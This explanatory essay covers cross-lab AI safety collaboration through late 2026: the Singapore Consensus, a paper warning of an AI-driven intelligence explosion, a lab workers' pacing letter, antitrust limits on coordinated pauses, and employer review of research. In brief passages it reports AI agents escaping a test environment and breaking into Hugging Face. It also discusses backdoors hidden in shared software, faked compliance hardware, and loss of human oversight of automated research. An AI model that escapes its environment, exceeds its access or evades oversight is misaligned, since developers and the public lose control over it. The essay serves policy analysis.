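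Both editions cite Bucknall and colleagues for this idea, and Bengio and Mindermann worked on all three documents. Bucknall and colleagues wrote about rival states, chiefly the United States and China, and examined four risks of cooperation. Joint work might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about some other sensitive technology, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

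They then applied these tests to four kinds of work. Methods for verifying claims about AI systems and written protocols for good practice seemed easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. They did not try to measure the benefits, so their paper can show that an area is relatively safe to share but not that anyone would gain by sharing it. The 2026 wording is therefore closer to what they studied.

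Incident reporting fits the idea well because a report that an agent escaped its test environment can help other developers check their own without revealing how to build a better agent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with a common definition of an incident, so that different countries' records are compatible. Existing databases rely on news articles and miss incidents that never become public.

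A company may still not want to report its incidents, even when reporting is in the companies' mutual interest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies have one incident each, and that reporting an incident harms the reporting company by 2 through embarrassment but benefits each of the others by 1. If all five report, each gains 4 − 2 = 2, compared with zero if nobody does. But a company that keeps quiet while the other four report gains 4, so each company has a reason to cheat.

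One solution is to show the reports only to companies that contribute their own. A company that stays silent then gains nothing, but joining is worthwhile only if at least three of the other four companies also join. If only two do, the gain is 2 − 2 = 0. Removing names from the reports, as Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020, would reduce what a company loses by reporting and make the system easier to start. The Singapore organizers call for shared reporting systems but don't work out the incentives. The aircraft comparison can also make the problem look easier than it is.

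Some newer examples are less demanding. Singapore AISI proposes that developers share filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons from training data. No company benefits from having this material in its data, and filters are easy to share. Hardware that can prove how a company uses its chips is a more doubtful case. The writers say that, if it works, it would let rivals check each other's commitments without exposing intellectual property. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that developing it jointly could require detailed knowledge of each side's hardware, and that a partner might include a way to fake compliance. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws.

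Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are a poor fit for sharing between competitors because, although testers need them, they can also improve the model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models. A company that shared such a discovery would help its competitors improve their products as well as their tests.

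The 2025 Singapore Consensus said a company might well want to tell others that a new system could help criminals, but warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition has no such warning. It calls better evaluation of dangerous capabilities an area of shared global interest and lists more reliable ways to elicit them among the research priorities. The executive summary still makes a general exception for sensitive intellectual property, but the section on evaluations does not mention that elicitation methods are among the subjects rivals have most reason to keep to themselves.

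## The intelligence explosion paper (September 2026)

"What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?" asks governments to prepare for AI systems that take over most of the research and development of their successors. GovAI published it with the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP) two months after the second Singapore Consensus. It is much more urgent than the Consensus, which had Sören Mindermann of CASP as one of its lead writers. Mindermann also helped produce this paper.

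Alan Chan of GovAI is the first author and Mindermann the last. The 20 authors listed between them include three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They also include Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic as affiliations. Dawn Song lists only Berkeley, though she is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The authors wrote in a personal capacity. They do not say who wrote which part, so readers can't tell how much of the text came from the executives.

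### A research workforce made of software

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on software advances, such as better training methods and data. Better chips require factories that take years to build, but a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately.

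In the feedback loop they describe, AI systems add to the labor available for AI research, and that labor produces better systems, which add still more labor. Older technologies have also helped improve themselves, as when engineers use computer chips to design new ones, but people have still done much of the work in each round. If AI does a growing share of the work, each improvement speeds up more of the process.

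Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could support an AI workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. They divide the computers' estimated output of about 10¹³ tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher. The second figure is roughly what models produced in one set of tests on tasks that gave them up to eight hours, about a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on this workforce, leaving none for customers.

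Part of the change has already happened. According to Anthropic's own figures, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and that good benchmark results do not always make real work more productive.

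The paper's best-known forecast is that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. It extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. This length doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Going from an eight-hour task to one of about 500 hours, or three months of work, takes six doublings, which would take 18 months at the recent pace or three and a half years at the older one. METR's usual measure also counts a length as reached when a model succeeds half the time, which is not reliable enough for a company to leave a project unattended. The paper rightly calls such extrapolations "tentative".

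### When the feedback accelerates and when it fades

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because good ideas may become harder to find. Chan and colleagues represent both effects with an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labor. A higher λ means extra labor helps more, and a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Once AI does all the research, the authors assume that E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1. They call this ratio the returns to research effort, r.

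If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, for example, each doubling of software quality would take about 15% longer than the one before, and the acceleration would never start. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data in three subfields of AI and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes each doubling take about 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

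The evidence for this calculation is thin. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for r includes values below 1. Computing power also grew quickly during the period the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues point out both problems, but also give reasons why r could be higher, such as improvements made after a model's main training, which most estimates leave out.

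The equation also cannot hold for long. If each doubling keeps taking 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, only two months after the predicted tenfold speedup. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper about the timing of such an explosion, notes that three researchers fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960. Their curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would still be alarming.

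Ord stresses how long each pass around the loop takes. In the calculation above, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a large training run today can last three months or more. Progress could keep to that schedule only if training became much faster, each new model were a much bigger improvement, or developers improved existing models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues discuss faster training and improving existing models, but say it is unclear how far either can go.

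Tasks that AI cannot do are another obstacle. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work on a ten-month project and AI does the rest instantly. The project takes one month, and faster AI cannot shorten it further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the research output AI gets from a given amount of computing on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The tasks left to people eventually limit what efficiency alone can achieve. The September paper combines efficiency and capability in a single quantity, A, and its authors admit that they don't know how to weigh one against the other.

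Experiments could also run short of computing power. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that a software-driven explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the labs has enough data to tell whether they must.

### How close is the threshold?

News reports gave different impressions of the paper. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) said that an explosion had not begun but that the newest systems were probably approaching the turning point. Olson wrote in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026) that the authors considered an explosion far from certain.

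Both are fair summaries of different claims. Chan and colleagues write that productivity gains from automation have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. They define this threshold in an endnote as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labor or computing power. An explosion also requires the acceleration to be dramatic. Progress that sped up by a few percent a year would cross the threshold without compressing years of progress into months. Exame's turning point is therefore when an explosion becomes possible, not when it starts. Olson is less accurate in writing that Chan and colleagues predict self-improving models "will create" an explosion, since the paper consistently uses "could".

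The claim about the threshold comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which finds that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. Chan and colleagues accept this finding and rely on it, and Cunningham gave them comments. Observers still disagree about how quickly the feedback will reach the threshold. In its report on a July 2025 workshop, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote that some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a step toward full automation, while others saw it as a "mundane extension" of existing software tools. The fast growth at Anthropic since then favors the first view, though a high share of approved code is compatible with either.

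### A speed limit without a speedometer

Chan and colleagues worry that dangers would arrive faster than defenses. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make vaccines and give them to each recipient. Researchers could lose the expertise to oversee work they no longer do. A state or company could also turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and fear of this could lead a rival to act first.

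The paper recommends that policymakers start by finding out what happens inside the companies. Governments could require reports and also place independent auditors there permanently, as American nuclear and banking regulators do with their own inspectors. The paper says governments should also prepare ways to slow automated research, such as pausing particular workloads in a data center, running some systems on networks cut off from the internet, and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It also calls for emergency plans and stronger checks on governments' own use of AI.

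Most of the recommendations are things policymakers "should consider". Chan and colleagues are blunter in the summary on GovAI's website, where they call the limit on capabilities a "speed limit". Both versions of the proposal depend on a measure of progress that does not exist. The authors leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work and do not say what level of automation should trigger a slowdown. Reporting is the most practical of their three requests because the other two depend on the data it would produce. They also warn that a government could misuse the power to limit AI progress by slowing every company except one it favors.

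### The letter of July 2026

Lab employees had already asked for some of this in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

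The copy of the public list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which a paper's author can't easily do. The named signatories include recruiters and salespeople as well as Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

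The number of signatures is evidence that concern extends well beyond a few executives, but readers can infer little from it about people's reasons. Someone who expects an explosion next year and someone who only wants a precaution could both sign. A letter's request also has to stay general, because every addition gives somebody a reason not to sign. A paper can discuss the risks of its own proposals and set out its reasons, so others can find mistakes in them. For example, a critic can dispute the estimate of r or show that experiments need more computing power, and either would weaken the case for urgency.

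At least four of the paper's 22 authors were also signatories: Pachocki, Clark, Song and Ben Bariach. Akrolsmir's copy lists Song under Meta and Bariach under Microsoft, while the paper lists them only under Berkeley and Oxford. If Bariach still worked at Microsoft in September, six of the 22 authors were lab staff, two more than the paper's affiliations suggest.

### Chief scientists and founders as authors

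"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had no authors who ran a company when they wrote it. Pachocki and Clark have much more influence over what their employers do. According to Qubit's account of the intelligence explosion paper, *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), OpenAI wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, so Pachocki, its chief scientist, is warning about something his own company is trying to build.

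This makes the warning more credible in one way, because executives rarely volunteer that their main project could escape human control. But claiming that AI will soon do the work of millions of researchers also makes the companies selling it look good, and rules for the most advanced developers could burden smaller rivals. Experts interviewed by Nolan explained the July letter more simply, saying that no company wants to slow down alone, so each wants a government to hold everyone to the same rules. That explanation probably applies to this paper too.

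Senior authors could also do some of what the paper calls for without waiting for a law. Chan and colleagues say that to estimate r, governments need to know how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Pachocki and Clark are well placed to press OpenAI and Anthropic to publish these figures, which are commercially sensitive and may have been left out of the paper for that reason.

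### Replies up to December 2026

Yann LeCun, often called a "godfather" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. HotNews.ro also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. The White House accord, which involves outside auditors, came a day after the paper, too soon for the paper to have caused it.

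The American government was not receptive to slowing down. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca* contrasts the paper with President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly, in which he rejected international control of AI and stressed winning the race with China. In October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked Hinton's forecasts, including his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, as harmful and unscientific. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to the Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika (2026). Huang's criticism doesn't apply directly to the September paper, which gives no probability of extinction. His company also sells the chips that a slowdown would leave idle.

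By November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) had cited the paper, along with a forecast from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Paul Christiano, by then on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, went further than the paper in three lectures that month, though he was not replying to it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research, and thinks developers should probably slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes Christiano's proposal as a pause in algorithmic progress at the frontier until security and alignment are ready. Christiano argues against waiting because slowing down in the middle of an explosion would be very costly, and because thieves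 could steal the systems that labs with weak security were holding back.

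## Who convenes the authors, and what competition law allows

A research institute and a university program published the intelligence explosion paper, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" began with two colleagues who sat at neighboring desks at Google. Other cross-lab papers had different kinds of convenor (the person or body that brings the authors together and manages the draft). Few papers state who paid for them, so parts of the last column are inferences from the authors' employers.

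| Convenor | Example | Who chose the participants | Who managed the draft | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few colleagues | "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" | Amodei and Olah | The authors | Their employers, through salaries |
| One lab | The 2023 paper on model evaluation | Mainly Google DeepMind staff | Shevlane's team at DeepMind | Mainly DeepMind |
| A non-profit | The 2025 interpretability review | Apollo Research | Lee Sharkey of Apollo | Schmidt Sciences |
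| An industry body | The Frontier Model Forum's issue briefs | The Forum and its member companies | The Forum's staff | The member companies |
| A host state | The Singapore Consensus | The organizers | Three lead writers and a secretariat | Singapore's government, at least in staff time |

A few colleagues can write a coherent agenda because each understands all of it, but they will mostly cover what they already work on. The 2016 paper, for example, had no advice for managers or regulators. A lab can draw on more people, including some who have seen unreleased models, but its paper may favor the lab's interests, as when Shevlane and colleagues left most of the early testing to developers' own staff.

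Outside institutions have more freedom to criticize than industry bodies, which need their members' support. Apollo's review dwelt on the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders while Anthropic and DeepMind were both using them. Korbak, at a government institute, and Balesni, at a non-profit, started the chain-of-thought paper and got staff of five labs to sign a warning about how labs train their models. Singapore could bring in both Huawei and OpenAI, which an American lab probably could not have done, but its organizers left out policy research and most questions about which work to do first.

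### Puerto Rico, 2015

In January 2015, before any of the seven papers existed, the Future of Life Institute, then a new non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. It invited academics, people worried about superintelligence and people from industry, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. It kept journalists out so that everyone could speak freely.

Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying document, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". All three worked at universities, so it isn't a cross-lab paper, but lab researchers were among the thousands who signed an open letter endorsing its general aim. The document covers economics, law and ethics as well as computer science. Its technical part separates verification from validity, and also covers security against attackers and the ability to correct a running system.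 The Singapore Consensus, which had Russell and Tegmark on its committee, made a similar distinction between verification and validity ten years later.

The institute could also fund the research the document recommended. A convenor with a grant program can influence researchers who never read its agenda closely. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, and by July 2015 it had chosen 37 projects to receive about $7 million.

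### OpenAI and Berkeley, 2023

OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a university group, ran a workshop on confidence-building measures. These are steps rival states take to reduce mistrust and avoid accidental escalation, such as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley led the writing of the proceedings, published in August 2023. Their co-authors included Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, a competing lab.

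The participants proposed six measures for large AI models:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing reports of incidents
- documents that describe a model and its limits, such as system cards
- watermarks and other records of where content came from
- joint red teaming and simulated crises
- sharing datasets and evaluations

Proceedings record what people suggested, so participants commit to less than they would in a joint position. Even so, some chose to remain anonymous. OpenAI's staff worked with a university, as they had on the 2020 report, which grew out of an April 2019 workshop. Working with a university brought in expertise that the company lacked, and probably made the result look less like an OpenAI product.

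### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), called it an "industry-supported non-profit" in testimony to a congressional subcommittee and named six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. The forum runs a fund for safety research and publishes briefs on subjects such as capability thresholds and tests for biological risks.

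The Frontier Model Forum also gives its members a channel for information they would not publish. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, Forum staff spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. All the members signed in March 2025, and sharing is voluntary. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the agreement as covering flaws that could compromise a model (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to attack or manipulate one, and "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm.

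Members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. Outsiders have to take this largely on trust. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether or how anyone would enforce it.

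The channel has commercial uses too. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect competitors who train cheap imitations on their models' outputs. These copies are a safety problem because they may lack the original's safeguards, but they also take customers from the three companies.

### Can a convenor with ties to the labs be neutral?

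An organization funded by the labs has a reason not to offend them. In its January 2026 brief on chain-of-thought monitoring, the Forum declined to recommend that companies disclose their models' reasoning to the public. There are decent safety arguments for that position, but it also suits the members commercially, and readers cannot tell how much the commercial interest mattered.

Convenors without lab funding have other ties to the labs. Korbak moved from the UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI after the chain-of-thought paper came out. Apollo needs the labs' cooperation to test their models before release. A researcher who may want a job or early access has some reason to soften criticism of the labs, though neither case shows that anyone did.

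The usual reply is that people without such ties don't know enough. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports a similar complaint from industry insiders, who doubt that the US government's testing center has the expertise or money to examine the most advanced models. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set benchmarks for the three companies' safety promises and might test models itself. The companies wanted to launch it without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, though they approached former White House officials to lead it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should be responsible for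 its own products.

The reply is a good argument for having lab employees write and review safety papers, but not for having a lab choose the questions or approve the final draft. Singapore came close to separating these roles, with company staff commenting on a text that a mostly academic committee oversaw. But Meserole sat on the 2026 committee, as did Meta's Dawn Song, whom Singapore AISI lists only under Berkeley.

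### What American law forbids

Competitors who cooperate can break the law even when they mean well. In an appendix to the 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues explain how this applies to labs in the United States, where antitrust (competition) law prohibits "unreasonable" restraints on trade. Courts judge whether a restraint is unreasonable mainly by its effect on consumers.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output, rig bids or divide up a market are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without considering the reasons for them. Courts apply this rule because they have learned from experience that such agreements are nearly always harmful.

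Most other agreements fall under the *rule of reason*. The court looks at the industry, at conditions before and after the agreement, and at the restraint's history, nature and effects, then decides whether the restraint unreasonably restricts competition. It weighs benefits such as new products, shared know-how and savings from larger scale against harms such as weaker competition on price or output, more uniform products and slower progress. The 2020 analysis counted slower progress as a harm to consumers, but by 2026 some AI executives were asking for progress to slow.

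Safety is hard to use as a defense in US antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its code of ethics' ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy behind antitrust law. Congress had decided in favor of competition, and the Court would not accept a defense that assumed competition itself was unreasonable.

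Some safety benefits still count. If two labs test each other's models and both products become more reliable, their customers gain, and the labs can present that as an ordinary benefit of cooperation. But the engineers claimed that less competition would make the public safer, and labs that agreed to slow down would have to claim the same.

The legal researcher Felstead suggests in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a court might still treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought anything from the labs. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the difference is mostly one of scale.

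### A list, a test result and a delay

Publishing a list of research problems carries very little antitrust risk. Nobody withdraws a product or learns a competitor's plans, and anyone can use the list. The risk would grow if labs agreed to follow a recommendation that limited their products. For example, if they agreed to avoid looped transformers to keep their models' reasoning readable, AI could become more expensive, and a court would want to know what consumers got in return. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

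American law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would restrict competition. Chan and colleagues addressed their proposed speed limit to policymakers, which is legally much safer than OpenAI and Anthropic agreeing on one between themselves.

Sharing test results is usually legally defensible, but it depends on the results. In a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to raise concerns. *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, contrasts such information with prices, costs, customers and strategic plans. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models resembles a software vulnerability. The 2025 joint evaluation by Anthropic and OpenAI also looks fairly safe legally, because it covered models already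 on sale and the companies published their findings.

Information about an unreleased model's abilities is more sensitive, because competitors can learn from it what a developer plans to release and perhaps when. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to withhold most details until release to avoid speeding up the AI race, and doing so should also reduce antitrust risk.

The Forum's work against copying may also protect its members' prices, because it helps them block cheaper imitators. When asked about this work in April 2026, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to discuss it but said his staff monitored such collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

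Of these activities, agreeing to delay a model carries by far the most legal risk, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger is under control.

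If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. This is why Anthropic could suspend its own releases in November 2026. A formal contract between the labs to pause could be illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

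An effective pause needs firm commitments, notice to the other labs, verification and penalties for cheating, all of which are also evidence of an agreement. The 2020 report recommended verification so that labs could trust each other's restraint, but if that restraint is illegal, verification also makes the violation easier to prove.

### No new guidelines yet

For 24 years, companies could consult federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew them in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, the agencies asked for ideas about a replacement (DLA Piper, *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines*, 2026). The comment period ran until 21 May, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. In its submission, the advocacy group CEI asked for explicit protection for joint work on AI safety. The Frontier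 Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing information.

In the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern and said his department might update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance for AI, but nobody had yet asked for a meeting (Perfil, *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

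Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The same day, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the experts whose views the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published in November opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. A company can already describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. As of December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines or any guidance specific to AI safety.

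Guidance would help only partly, because it describes how the federal agencies plan to use their discretion but doesn't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. One such suit came nine days after Amodei's essay, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives' public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one.

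Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that existing statutes give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the legal risk of joint research ventures, but it is poorly suited to agreements to do less research. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he considers this the least likely solution in the near term.

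## Employer approval and signing in a personal capacity

A lab's lawyers may worry about confidentiality as well as competition law when an employee wants to publish. Lab employees normally owe their company confidentiality, and they can easily reveal something by accident when writing with people from other organizations. A lab therefore usually reviews a paper before an employee's name goes on it, even if a university or non-profit is publishing it.

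Reviewers look for confidential information, such as how the company trains its models. Lawyers consider whether an opponent could quote a sentence in court, and whether the company should first apply for a patent, since in many countries publishing an invention can forfeit the right to patent it. Communications staff consider how the press might report the paper. Managers may want to delay a paper that shows competitors what the next product can do.

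Safety research may also need review for reasons that have little to do with the company's interests. Shevlane and colleagues point out that test questions about a dangerous ability could help someone train a model to have it. They also compare gain-of-function research on viruses to some experiments that deliberately make a model dangerous. A reviewer who blocks a paper because of such risks may be right, and the author may be unable to tell outsiders why it never appeared.

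OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published general principles on publishing research, but they do not appear to have published full procedures stating who can refuse a paper, on what grounds, and whether the author can appeal. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make it more important to share safety and policy research. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish work that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Neither statement is specific enough for an employee to tell whether she may co-write a paper that criticizes how labs train their models.

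Miles Brundage led the 2020 report while at OpenAI. When he left the company in October 2024, he wrote that it had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he considered important. He had helped write several versions of its publication policy and thought some limits were reasonable, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

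### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Outsiders know about these reviews mostly from disputes. The best documented began at Google in late 2020 over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, wrote it with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. They argued that these models use a great deal of energy, absorb biases from more text than anyone can check, and produce fluent language without understanding it. Google was building such models and already used one in its search engine.

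Google first approved the paper for submission to a conference, then told the authors to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't answer. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

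Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's side in an email he later made public. He wrote that the authors had shared the draft only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the draft ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said that researchers, ethicists and policy advisers review each paper to check whether it gives a full enough picture. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, responded that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

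Both accounts could be accurate if Google reviewed some subjects more strictly than others. Reuters reported later that month that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics" earlier in the year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before working on subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. The researchers then removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube, from the paper.

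Dean's complaint about missing research may have been fair, but authors can usually fix that with a few more citations, so it is hard to see why it required withdrawing the paper or removing names. The conference accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021 with four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. Google had fired her in February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. According to a note in the paper, seven people wrote it, and their employer required some of them to remove their names.

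### Helen Toner and OpenAI's board

Helen Toner was not an OpenAI employee, so the company had no ordinary power to review her work. In 2023 she sat on the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI and worked at CSET, the Georgetown policy center. That October she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published "Decoding Intentions", a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make promises credible by making a sacrifice. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude. They wrote that by doing so Anthropic had avoided the "frantic corner-cutting" that the release of ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

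According to the New York Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He considered the paper dangerous to the company because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board, including Toner, dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days.

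In 2024, Toner said on a podcast that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He cited a law firm's review, which found that the board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or security. That finding does not settle what Altman told the directors about Toner.

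Altman had a point about how people read such papers, because a director has duties to the organization and readers may assume that her criticism draws on inside knowledge. But they could assume the same about a chief scientist who signs a paper in a personal capacity.

### DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI's economists

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors had to convince several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. One researcher said DeepMind had blocked a paper that compared its Gemini model unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. The same researcher said DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation.

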